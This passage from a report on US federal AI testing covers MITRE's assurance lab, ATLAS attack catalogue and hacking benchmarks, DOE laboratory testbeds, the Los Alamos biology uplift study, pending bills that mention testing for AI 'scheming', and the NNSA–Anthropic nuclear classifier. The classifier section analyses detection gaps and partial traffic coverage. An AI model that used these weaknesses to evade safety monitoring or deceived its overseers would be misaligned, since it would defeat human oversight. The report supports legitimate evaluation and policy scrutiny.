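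To manage that risk, the agency could avoid using the model on very long files, or have the software list every medical opinion beside the summary. The testers would then measure the error rate again, since a fix can fail or cause a new problem. The finished plan also has rules for keeping records, tracking versions, handling incidents and monitoring the system in use. If the developer replaced the model, the plan could require testers to run the 500 claims again before any caseworker saw the new version.

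The process does not produce a pass or fail result. Robbins and colleagues acknowledge that some people may still find the remaining risk too high, and they note that the field has no standard for how much assurance a high-stakes system needs. Two agencies could therefore follow every step and accept very different error rates.

An agency can also stop after any step. This saves money if discovery turns up a fatal problem, but an agency could stop before the testing and still tell the public it had used MITRE's process. In the paper's example of a government purchase, the office buying the system is responsible for the plan and chooses the testers. The testers are supposed to work independently, but they have the same reason to please the customer as MITRE's center would have with the Navy's engine model.

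### The AI Assurance and Discovery Lab

MITRE opened the lab on March 25, 2024, at its headquarters in McLean, Virginia. At the opening, MITRE (2024) invited federal agencies, "and soon private companies," to bring in AI systems and explore their risks. Its examples of suitable uses included national security, healthcare and transportation. The lab can also help agencies write requirements for systems they do not have yet.

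Much of the lab's equipment records how people use AI. In slides from August 2024, MITRE (2024) described two rooms where staff can simulate a job and observe people doing it with an AI system. A web-based program, the Human-Centered AI Test Harness, tracks what users do on screen and collects their opinions. For example, it could show whether caseworkers opened the original claim file or relied on the AI's summary. In a separate software environment, staff can check whether an application built on a language model retrieves the right documents and whether it makes things up.

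The lab began with five pilots: a policy search tool, a program that recommends courses of action, a microscope, a hospital robot and a biometric system. Robbins and colleagues call the pilots "lightweight, rapid investigations." MITRE has published the most detail about the robot, which finds a patient's room, measures vital signs with a camera and enters them in the medical record.

The staff identified 58 risks in the completed robot. They worried most that it would record data for the wrong patient or get lost, so they added several independent identity checks and a kind of indoor GPS. They then tested the robot in simulation and with human participants. They concluded that they had controlled the risks adequately, although they had not carried out their written plan for long-term monitoring.

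The robot is a good demonstration of the method but weak evidence of independence, because MITRE was testing its own work. MITRE bought the robot platform and wrote the software that made it autonomous.

A better example is MITRE's test of a microscope to which a commercial company had added AI to help pathologists find cancer cells. MITRE's team wrote software to alter the images, for example by changing the focus and lighting, and found that these changes caused problems in identifying potentially cancerous cells. MITRE reported this unwelcome result to the company and suggested refining the technology before using it in a clinic.

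The review of identity-checking systems found that face matching could work better for some demographic groups than others and that the document checks were vulnerable to falsified data. MITRE suggested looking up documents in an online database when security matters most.

MITRE has published little about the lab's cases since those August 2024 slides. The published cases contain no error rates, and no other laboratory appears to have repeated the tests. The cases therefore do not support the claim in *AI Assurance*, MITRE's web page on the lab, that the lab sets "the gold standard" for AI assurance.

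### ATLAS and red teaming

MITRE also maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It draws on attacks observed in the real world and on realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. Its entries describe attackers' goals (tactics) and methods for achieving them (techniques), and a companion list suggests defenses. More than 100 organizations from government and industry have helped shape ATLAS.

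A red team testing the claims model could use ATLAS to plan its attack. MITRE's guide tells the team to learn the system from its designers, choose attacks that resemble known adversary behavior, carry them out and report the impact. The team then works with the system's defenders to fix the weaknesses. Software called Arsenal automates some of the attacks.

Working closely with the designers saves time and often leads to better attacks, but the designers could also steer the team toward parts of the system they have already secured. Because ATLAS is public, an outsider who knew which techniques the team had tried could look for gaps. Even a team that tried every technique in ATLAS could miss a new kind of attack, since the catalogue includes only attacks that have been observed or demonstrated.

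MITRE also wants organizations to use ATLAS to share AI incidents. In June 2024 it held a closed meeting of more than 150 people from over 20 agencies. According to the summary in MITRE's *AI Assurance* (2024), one speaker called ATLAS "the platform" on which to model incident reporting. The panelists also wanted a national network of assurance labs in which FFRDCs would play a critical role. MITRE, which had opened a lab ten weeks earlier, stood to benefit from that recommendation.

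### The Federal AI Sandbox

The sandbox is a $20 million supercomputer in Ashburn, Virginia, that began operating in late 2024. It has 248 NVIDIA H100 chips, and all of MITRE's federal sponsors may use it, according to MITRE (2026). It can hold sensitive unclassified information, which could include veterans' medical files, but it is not approved for classified work.

Agencies can evaluate models in MITRE's Federal AI Sandbox, but they seem to use it mainly to build them. MITRE announced the first three projects in October 2024, covering weather prediction, cybersecurity and benefits processing. Its chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, said at the time that he wanted to train new models from scratch as well as host other people's, MeriTalk reported. The weather project involves the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the National Weather Service, according to NVIDIA.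 By 2026 MITRE had added work on imagery and aerospace language. Manchenton's *Top Publication Honors Impact of MITRE's Federal AI Sandbox* describes the first year's projects but doesn't give the number of agencies or any measured results. The projects are evidence that agencies use the sandbox, but not that it has improved their testing.

MITRE also uses the same machine for its own research. Nextgov's *NVIDIA and MITRE team up on an AI sandbox* (2024) reported that Clancy thought the work could inform future requirements for vendors. An agency that has tried a prototype will probably write better requirements. But suppose MITRE builds a prototype claims assistant in the sandbox, helps the department turn its features into requirements, and then tests commercial products against them. A product that took a different approach could score badly even if it helped caseworkers more. MITRE would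 not profit from this, but its engineers might understandably be attached to their own design.

### A benchmark for aviation language

In September 2025 MITRE and the FAA introduced the Aerospace Language Understanding Evaluation (ALUE), a set of tests for language models that work with aviation text. MITRE made it available to airlines, universities and others, who can run it on their own computers (MITRE, 2025).

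The tasks include identifying hazards, finding an aircraft's tail number in a document, labeling parts of air traffic control messages and summarizing accounts of aviation events. Multiple-choice questions are easy to score because each has one correct option. For summaries, a second language model breaks the text into separate claims and judges each one. Suppose a good summary would contain 10 facts, and the model writes 8 claims, of which 6 are correct and match facts on the list. Its precision is 6 out of 8, or 75 percent, and its recall is 6 out of 10, or 60 percent. The combined score, called F1, is

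$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67.$$

A summary's score is only as reliable as the model that grades it. In the sample commands for MITRE's *ALUE*, the same small OpenAI model writes and grades the summaries, although MITRE recommends elsewhere in the instructions using a separate judge to reduce bias. An airline that copied the sample commands without reading further could end up with a model grading its own summaries.

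The developers found that general-purpose models struggled with aviation tasks unless the prompt was clearly structured and included worked examples. A low score can therefore result from a poorly written prompt as well as from a poor model, so anyone comparing two models should publish the prompts along with the scores.

ALUE also covers only part of aviation. It concentrates on the national airspace and air traffic management, while *Pre-Flight* (2026), a separate benchmark, tests operational knowledge that commercial users need. With ALUE, MITRE and the FAA gave outsiders a test they could run and criticize. This was more useful for credibility than ranking models or naming one that was ready for use, neither of which they did when they announced it.

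### Tests of hacking ability

MITRE has published cybersecurity test results for named AI models. In spring 2024, its researchers began a project to measure how much AI could help an attacker break into computer networks. *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's framework and three trial benchmarks.

One benchmark, the Threat Actor Competency Test, consists of multiple-choice questions about attack scenarios. A basic version has 30 questions covering 44 known techniques, according to Cyber Security News, and the software changes details such as usernames so that a model cannot memorize the answers. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, answered all 30 correctly, while Mixtral 8x22B, from the French company Mistral, scored 60 percent. Kouremetis and colleagues report that R1 was the first model to answer more than 90 percent of their challenging knowledge questions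 correctly.

To test whether a model could carry out an attack, not just answer questions about one, the team used CyberLayer, a simulated network that responds to typed commands as a real one would. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*, the researchers can watch which tools a model chooses, how it reacts to failure and how easily a defender would notice it. Meta's Llama models and Mistral's Mixtral models did markedly better in the simulation than earlier models had. A defender can learn more from the simulation than from the quiz, because a model that scores well on the quiz is less dangerous if its attacks are easy to detect.

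These results are now old. As of August 2025, the team planned to test more models and share its findings, but its public results appear to stop with models from early 2025. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that newer models such as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were quickly becoming too capable for older kinds of cyber tests.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results on both of those models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the tasks would have become about six times longer in the year after MITRE's paper. MITRE may have tested newer models privately for its sponsors, but outsiders cannot know.

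### What reaches the public

MITRE can publish work that a sponsor has paid for. *Enhancing Evaluation and Testing of AI-Enabled Systems in the DoD* (Pomales, Morris-King and colleagues, 2024), a presentation on testing military AI, lists the Pentagon office that sponsored it, the contract number and the approval for public release. ALUE has a similar notice with its FAA contract number. Readers can therefore see who paid, which many company reports do not disclose.

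However, the published work is mostly about methods. Findings about a particular product usually go to the sponsor or the manufacturer. MITRE's summaries of the microscope and identity-checking cases do not name a product. A hospital considering an AI microscope could learn that one such product needed more work, but not which one.

MITRE has sensible reasons for withholding some results. A forger could exploit a list of the false documents a system accepts, and a company might refuse to share an unfinished product if it expected bad publicity. But for a system such as the claims model, the department could safely publish the model's version, the number of claims in the test and the rate of serious omissions. Veterans could then judge whether the test covered enough cases, without seeing anyone's medical records.

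### Testing for private companies

The microscope case shows that the lab was giving reports to at least one company within months of opening. MITRE did not say in its opening announcement or the slides what kind of contract covers private work or who paid for the microscope test.

The rules allow a company to become a client of MITRE in at least two ways. It could be an outside client of one of MITRE's FFRDCs if the sponsoring agreement permitted it, and the center's duties on conflicts and disclosure would then apply. Or MITRE, acting as a corporation outside its FFRDCs, could sign an ordinary contract or partnership agreement with the company, and a sponsor might then never hear about the client.

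MITRE could have a conflict of interest if the developer of the claims model paid it for advice in the spring and the Department of Veterans Affairs ordered a test in the fall. If the same staff did both jobs, they would be judging whether their own advice had worked, and they might know about weaknesses they had promised to keep confidential. MITRE could assign different staff to the test, but it would also have to restrict access to the lab's shared collection of past investigations, which both groups might use. The simplest solution would be for MITRE to tell the department about the earlier work and let it choose another tester.

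MITRE has a policy on its researchers' personal financial interests. The policy could cover an engineer who owned shares in the developer, but it does not address MITRE's own income from a client. MITRE did not describe any separation between private and FFRDC work in the lab's opening announcement or the August slides.

MITRE's testing for private developers can also take business from commercial firms that sell AI red teaming. Gallo lists competition with the private sector and "mission creep" among the concerns of Congress.

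### MITRE's claim to independence

MITRE says it has no owners or shareholders, does not develop or sell products, does not compete with industry, and may not lobby. It concludes that its staff can work with "no political or commercial pressures."

The claim about commercial pressure is largely convincing when MITRE tests a product for an agency. MITRE has no shareholders who would gain if the claims model passes, and it has no rival model to sell. Its critical report on the microscope is consistent with the claim.

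The claim is weaker where MITRE has partners. NVIDIA helped build the sandbox, supplies its software and helps train its users. NVIDIA also makes AI models, so an agency should be cautious about asking MITRE to compare one with a competitor's. The claim about political pressure is hard to accept at all, since most of MITRE's work depends on federal agencies and the Pentagon ended IDA's testing tasks within weeks.

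MITRE's commercial ties may also grow through Federal Frontier Labs, a planned set of partnerships with industry that MITRE says will develop "next-generation AI architectures" and advance commercial uses of AI. Agencies may get better technology from these partnerships. But if one of them helped a company build a claims model, MITRE's center would have good reason to decline to test it.

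## AI testbeds at the Energy Department's laboratories

MITRE can check whether the disability-claims model leaves out a medical opinion, but judging whether a chatbot's advice on growing a pathogen would work takes a different kind of specialist, which the Energy Department's national laboratories employ. The laboratories also have some of the world's fastest computers, buildings approved for classified work and thousands of scientists with hard problems to try on a model. Yet they have published few results from their AI tests, and those results are more informative about the models' usefulness than about their dangers.

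### What the laboratories can do that others cannot

Scale AI could build its chemistry benchmark with experts from outside the government. A test of weapons knowledge is harder to write because the tester has to know which details a weapon builder would need, and many of those details are secret. The answer key and any correct answers the model gives are then secret too, so the test has to run in a building and on a computer approved for classified data, as NNSA's nuclear tests of Claude did. According to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE*, the department has test computers for open science, sensitive unclassified information and classified data, and lets several other agencies use its machines.

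Large computers help testers find rare failures. Suppose an attack gets past a model's safeguards once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who tries it 100 times has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it succeed. After 30,000 attempts the chance is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{30{,}000} \approx 0.95.$$

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee runs many attacks on AI models at once on its Frontier supercomputer, using software it introduced in *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery*. Running attacks in parallel helps less when a commercial model runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer controls how many requests the laboratory can send.

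Photon belongs to the Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research, which Oak Ridge founded in 2023. The center studies attacks on AI in areas including satellite imagery, drones and biometric systems, and tests AI cyber defenses on a simulated network. In *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Oak Ridge calls the center the nation's "premier research center" for AI risks and describes its tools and facilities, but gives no findings about a named model.

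### The testing mandate since 2023

In Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, President Biden directed the energy secretary to build evaluation tools and testbeds (facilities for rigorous, repeatable tests) to show whether AI might help create nuclear, biological or chemical threats or endanger critical infrastructure. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* summarizes the order.

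The department counts dedicated AI testbeds at seven laboratories. Many of these testbeds are for trying out new chips from companies such as Cerebras and Groq, so the count is a poor measure of safety testing. Laboratory teams also use testbeds for red teaming, but the department does not say how many do.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Three days later he told agencies to look for actions taken under it that might conflict with his own AI policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them, according to the text that Counsel Stack reprints. The laboratories' programs survived, though they no longer had the order behind them. In the Department of Energy's *What is Super Intelligence?*, the department still lists adversarial testing against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. (The government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence,"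 as Terrill (2026) explained in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.)

The department's testbed page is modest evidence that the work continues, because agencies often leave pages up after work stops. On that page, the department still promises to work with the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a name the government dropped in June 2025. Livermore's launch of two new testbeds in 2026 is better evidence.

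Funding for this work comes from different sources. Los Alamos paid for its main published study from its own research fund. The department's cybersecurity office developed the new testbeds with Livermore, and its announcements don't include a budget for either one. Outsiders would therefore struggle to work out how much the department spends on testing whether AI is dangerous.

### Useful to whom?

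A test of usefulness measures whether a trained scientist works better with a model, while a test of danger measures whether the model brings someone closer to making a weapon they could not otherwise make. The same result can be good in one test and bad in the other. For example, a model that teaches a beginner to alter bacteria is a good tutor and possibly a security problem.

To measure how dangerous an AI is, a laboratory needs beginners as participants, a comparison group without AI and a clear idea of the attacker. Measuring usefulness instead requires experts who can spot a plausible mistake.

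### Los Alamos: beginners in a biology laboratory

In July 2024 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced that it would work with OpenAI to evaluate the dangers of AI models. Earlier studies had mostly tested whether a model could help people write a plan. Los Alamos wanted to know whether a model could help them carry one out, since a beginner with perfect instructions can still ruin an experiment.

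*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot study that followed. The researchers recruited 10 Los Alamos employees with no experience of laboratory biology and split them at random into two groups of five. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Each person had to insert a gene for proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin, into *E. coli* bacteria and get the bacteria to produce it. The task took three days and posed little hazard, but required skills that an attacker might also need. Participants worked separately, under observation, and could try twice.

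| Result | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed day one on the first attempt | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Completed all three days on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Produced proinsulin that a laboratory test could detect | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The third row follows the paper's table of individual results. The paper's text gives the same totals but mentions only one internet user who succeeded on the second attempt, while the table shows two.

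The gap on the first attempt looks large, but it comes down to two people. Four participants finished on their first attempt. If ChatGPT made no difference, the chance that at least three of those four would be in the ChatGPT group is

$$\frac{\binom{5}{3}\binom{5}{1}+\binom{5}{4}\binom{5}{0}}{\binom{10}{4}} = \frac{55}{210} \approx 0.26.$$

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this favorable to ChatGPT about a quarter of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small for a statistically significant result. They also considered the task too easy because most of the internet group completed it, although experts had helped participants who got stuck.

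The researchers' observations may be more useful than the scores. In an early trial with voice and video, ChatGPT repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers inferred that instructions for specific equipment are a weak point for beginners, and that a developer might hinder attackers by having its model refuse to give such instructions.

The Los Alamos researchers argue that such studies should record where people fail rather than pursue statistical significance, because people differ so much in skill and motivation. Recording failures is a good way to find places for safeguards, but it is less useful to an official deciding whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one, which requires a measured difference. Under the researchers' rule of thumb, a study of a very determined attacker might need at least 100 people in the AI group. *Measuring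 Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a report on a later and larger randomized trial, describes the Los Alamos work as one of several studies that were very small, short or both.

The study was also slow. The paper came out 17 months after the announcement, when OpenAI already had newer models than o1. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that nobody can repeat such an experiment for every release. They suggest running a few large experiments, finding exactly where AI helps, and turning those points into simulated tests for later models.

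The paper's disclosures are good. It names the fund that paid for the work, states that OpenAI supplied the models, acknowledges technical help from two OpenAI employees and lists each participant's result. It claims only that the results are consistent with uplift. The laboratory's newsletter was less careful. Five months before the paper, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) stated that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors," without mentioning that there were only 10 participants.

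### Argonne and the AI Jam

Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, has published a method for testing usefulness. Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues (2025), in *EAIRA*, combine four kinds of test:

- Multiple-choice questions measure what a model knows.
- Open questions with known solutions measure whether it can reason or write working code.
- In "lab-style" experiments, researchers take a model through a real problem, such as designing an algorithm, and examine its answers in detail.
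- In "field-style" experiments, many researchers bring their own problems and rate the answers, and software summarizes the ratings.

At a field-style session in November 2024, researchers held 180 conversations with OpenAI's o1-preview model and reported notable novelty in 21 percent of their responses. Working scientists are better placed than most people to recognize a new idea, but these were volunteers giving their opinions that day, before anyone could find out whether the ideas worked.

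On February 28, 2025, nine laboratories held a much larger session, the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam, using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's *The First-Ever "Scientist AI Jam Session"* reports that about 1,500 scientists asked more than 4,000 research questions in over 20,000 prompts. That is about 13 prompts per scientist, enough for a first impression of a model but not for a careful study. OpenAI's account gives no performance scores. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2025) promised a follow-up report on how scientists could use the models.

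Argonne National Laboratory's *1000-Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025) describes rules that gave the AI companies a good deal of control over the event's data. Scientists chose which of their prompts and notes to share, and laboratory leaders removed sensitive material. Each company could then flag items for removal from the sessions that used its models. The companies also had to review any publication based on the data, for a period that the organizers had yet to set. No publication could link a result to a named model unless every participating company agreed, so a company whose model did badly could block a ranking.

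The companies could also train their models on the data. This was a fair exchange for a joint research day, since the scientists wanted better tools and the companies wanted to know what to improve. But training on the questions makes them unsuitable for later tests, which is why Scale kept DualChem's questions private.

### Livermore's tests for the power grid

Livermore's two new testbeds measure how robust AI is in the energy industry. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) introduced one of them, Mjölnir, in April. A utility uploads a model that helps it run the grid, and the testbed attacks the model to test whether it misbehaves or reveals private data. The utility can then compare several models under the same attacks.

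In July the department added Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and for AI agents that carry out tasks with software tools. It is based on the premise that ordinary benchmarks change only the model, while an agent's performance also depends on its instructions, tools and surroundings. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two methods.

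In "configuration transfer," the tester changes one or more parts of the setup and measures the effect. Suppose an agent correctly diagnoses 90 percent of simulated faults at a substation. If the rate falls to 60 percent when the tester rewrites only the instructions, the utility learns that the agent's accuracy depends heavily on their wording. In "limit discovery," the tester makes the task harder until the agent fails, for example by adding more faults at once.

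Utilities can use Stormbreaker to test an agent as a defender or as an attacker, so it can show both how useful and how dangerous the agent is. The department announced Stormbreaker without publishing any results.

### The interagency task force

The laboratories also test models as part of the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST announced the taskforce in November 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, with CAISI, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, as its chair. The founding members included the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Members lend one another experts and facilities, develop new evaluations, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises.

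NIST did not name the ten laboratories or describe their separate tasks. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PNNL Joins the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce* (2024) identifies the laboratory as one of the ten. CAISI probably negotiates with developers for access to their models while the laboratories supply specialists in weapons, biology and infrastructure.

The TRAINS task force continued after the Biden order ended. By May 2026 it had participants from more than 10 agencies, and *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reported that month that the task force would assess models before their release. Developers took part voluntarily, and the task force had not disclosed its benchmarks.

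The arrangement could make a laboratory a little more independent of its sponsor. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department and has no say in renewing a laboratory's contract, so if Livermore found a serious danger in a model, officials outside the Energy Department would probably hear about it. But those officials would still work for the same president, and NIST's announcement did not commit the task force to publishing its findings or sending them to Congress.

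### Bills for a permanent program

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want to make testing compulsory. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up an evaluation program. The program would cover any model whose training took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. A cluster of 25,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about 116 days to reach that threshold.

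Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers set during training). Anyone who released a covered model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would offer classified tests for loss of human control, use as a weapon by terrorists or foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming," or deceiving the people who built or run the system.

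Developers would have to take part in the program, but a company that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly in the tests, at least until Congress passed a further law. The program would give the developer a formal report. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on the test results, and would update it every year. The plan's options could include licensing and nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

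A developer that found a more efficient way to train a dangerous model could stay below the threshold, and changing the definition would require a joint resolution of Congress. An earlier Senate proposal, the *Department of Energy AI Act* of 2024, counted models with more than a trillion parameters as frontier AI, a measure with much the same problem.

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would guarantee Congress a regular account of the program's findings, but that account would have less protection than the nuclear stockpile reports. Each laboratory director signs a stockpile report that the secretary may not change. Under the bill, the secretary writes the plan, and laboratory scientists have no right to send Congress a separate view. The bill calls for independent outside assessments only "to the extent feasible."

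The bill's prospects look poor. It was introduced and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* showed no later action as of June 2026. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican on that committee, became a cosponsor in March. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her support might be enough to get the bill a hearing, but opposition from the AI industry could still stop it. The bill also provides no new money.

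The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025) is more modest and would not require developers to do anything. It would have NIST and the Energy Department build testbeds within two years to develop ways of measuring AI that federal agencies use, such as the disability-claims model. An earlier version passed the Commerce Committee but never received a full Senate vote, according to CDO Magazine. As of July 2026, the current version had not advanced since its introduction.

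A bill to strengthen the Commerce Department's role has advanced further in Congress. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee voted unanimously in June to write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year for it. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. All of these bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

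### Speeding up AI and testing it

The department's main AI program is the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) lists 297 research projects at 369 institutions in the first year, along with $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from partners. Graham (2026) reported in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* that the department announced $159 million in new project awards in October. By comparison, CAISI's appropriation for fiscal 2026 was at most $10 million.

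The two jobs partly overlap, because people promoting a product have good reason to pay for tests that make it more reliable. Scientists will not rely on a model that invents results, and a utility will not give an agent access to its equipment if an attacker can easily take control of the agent. The department presents Mjölnir as part of the Genesis Mission, and one of the mission's research challenges covers the cybersecurity of AI tools.

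President Trump's November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission gave the energy secretary 240 days to review which national laboratories could run robotic experiments under AI direction. Romero-Severson and colleagues consider a lack of practical skill, rather than of knowledge, to be one of the main barriers that keep untrained people from making biological weapons. A robot that carries out an AI's instructions lowers that barrier for whoever controls it. The laboratories guard their own robots, so the immediate risk is probably small, but the technology could spread to companies with weaker security. The Energy Department has the right experts to study this danger, but its largest AI program gives it less reason to pay for a test that might show that a line of research should slow down.

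Congress faced a similar problem with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics came to doubt that it could do both. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave safety regulation to a separate agency. The laboratories and the promotional work went to another agency, which soon became part of the new Energy Department. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would put both the promotion and the compulsory testing of AI under the energy secretary. As written, it lets the secretary decide whether the testers get a separate budget and a chain of command outside the Genesis Mission, though it could require both.

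## Testing Claude for nuclear risk in a Top Secret system

NNSA's testing of Claude, which began in 2024, is the best-documented classified evaluation of a commercial AI model. Government nuclear specialists spent about a year trying to get weapons information out of the model, then helped its developer, Anthropic, build a filter to detect dangerous conversations. The filter's test scores are public, but the specialists' findings about the model are secret, and Anthropic sees only an outline of them.

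### From red teaming to a filter

Anthropic's main account dates the partnership to April 2024, while its system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models) date it to February. The two sides may have signed an agreement in February and started testing in April. In November 2024, Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that NNSA had been red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April to learn whether people could misuse it to develop weapons. The pilot ran through February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

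The specialists could not safely do this work on the public Claude website, which would send their questions to a company's servers. An expert's question can reveal a secret by showing which detail the expert considers important. Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, and NNSA's staff tested it in a Top Secret environment. Anthropic told Axios it believed this was the first use of a frontier model in such an environment.

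Neither NNSA nor Anthropic could have built the filter alone. NNSA knows which details would help someone build a weapon, but it does not run Claude and cannot screen the public's conversations with it. Anthropic runs Claude but lacks the knowledge to judge its answers. If Claude described part of a weapon, an Anthropic engineer might not be able to tell whether the description was right, and could not check without a clearance.

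NNSA used its red team's findings to write a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation is about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could receive, which made the project possible but meant leaving out anything too sensitive to share. A filter based on the list may therefore be weakest against the people who know most, such as engineers in another country's weapons program, because their questions could concern the details that NNSA left out.

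Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories. It credits the Energy Department's national laboratories as co-developers but does not name them or describe their share of the work, and it attributes the red teaming to NNSA staff. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the project an FFRDC carried out, or whether any laboratory scientist disagreed with the results.

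Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial prompts because it had to protect its users' data, although real conversations would have made the most realistic test. It generated the prompts, some concerning and some benign, from examples NNSA supplied. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the scores to NNSA, whose staff checked them against the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

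### What the scores mean

Anthropic announced the classifier on August 21, 2025, and said it was 96 percent accurate in preliminary testing. According to the company's technical account, the classifier labeled 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly, detected 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms.

The classifier therefore missed 5.2 percent of the concerning prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first described these errors as harmless conversations labeled harmful, but later corrected the story. Missing a concerning prompt could help someone build a weapon, while a false alarm could put an engineering student under suspicion.

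Anthropic did not give the number of benign prompts, but its three figures imply it. If a share $h$ of the prompts was concerning, the classifier's only errors were 5.2 percent of that share, so

$$1 - 0.052h = 0.962, \qquad h \approx 0.73.$$

About 220 of the 300 prompts were concerning, and the classifier missed 11 or 12 of them. The other 80 or so were benign.

A test with no false alarms in 80 tries does not show that the true rate is zero. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags a fraction $p$ of benign prompts. The chance that it flags none of $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$, and the 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

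$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 80 benign prompts, the bound is 3/80, or 3.75 percent. The test therefore cannot rule out that the classifier wrongly flags one in 27 benign nuclear conversations.

That uncertainty matters at the scale of a commercial chatbot. If people had a million benign conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects and 10 dangerous ones, the classifier would probably catch at least nine of the dangerous ones. The number of false alarms could vary widely with the true rate, and the test is consistent with both rows below.

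| False-alarm rate | False alarms in a million benign conversations | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 percent | 37,500 | About 1 in 4,000 |
| 0.01 percent | 100 | About 1 in 12 |

To bring the upper bound down to 0.01 percent, Anthropic would need to run 30,000 benign prompts without a false alarm. Generating that many would be easy, but checking them all would take NNSA's specialists a lot of work, although they could check a sample.

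The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble real conversations, but some real ones were harder to classify. After Anthropic put the classifier into use, news from the Middle East led people to ask Claude about nuclear weapons, and the classifier wrongly flagged some of those conversations. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as discussions of current events. The false-alarm rate in real use is therefore above zero, but a false alarm does not always reach a human reviewer or harm the user.

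The detection rate is also uncertain. It was measured on about 220 concerning prompts, so sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 91 to 97 percent. Anthropic did not say whether the published scores came from new prompts or from ones it had already used to refine the classifier. Reusing prompts would make the scores too favorable.

The share of traffic the classifier checks may matter more than either rate. At the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running it on an unspecified percentage of Claude's traffic. If that share were 10 percent, the chance of catching any one dangerous conversation would be about 9.5 percent, even if the classifier performed as well as it had in testing. Someone who returned many times would be easier to catch, since one flag could draw attention to the account.

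Anthropic offers one piece of evidence from outside the test set. Some of its red teamers, who did not know the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts during routine testing, and the classifier flagged them. This test is useful because nobody could tune the classifier to it. But Anthropic did not say how many prompts they sent, and a spy would try harder than a red teamer to make prompts look innocent.

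### Does a chatbot know anything dangerous about nuclear weapons?

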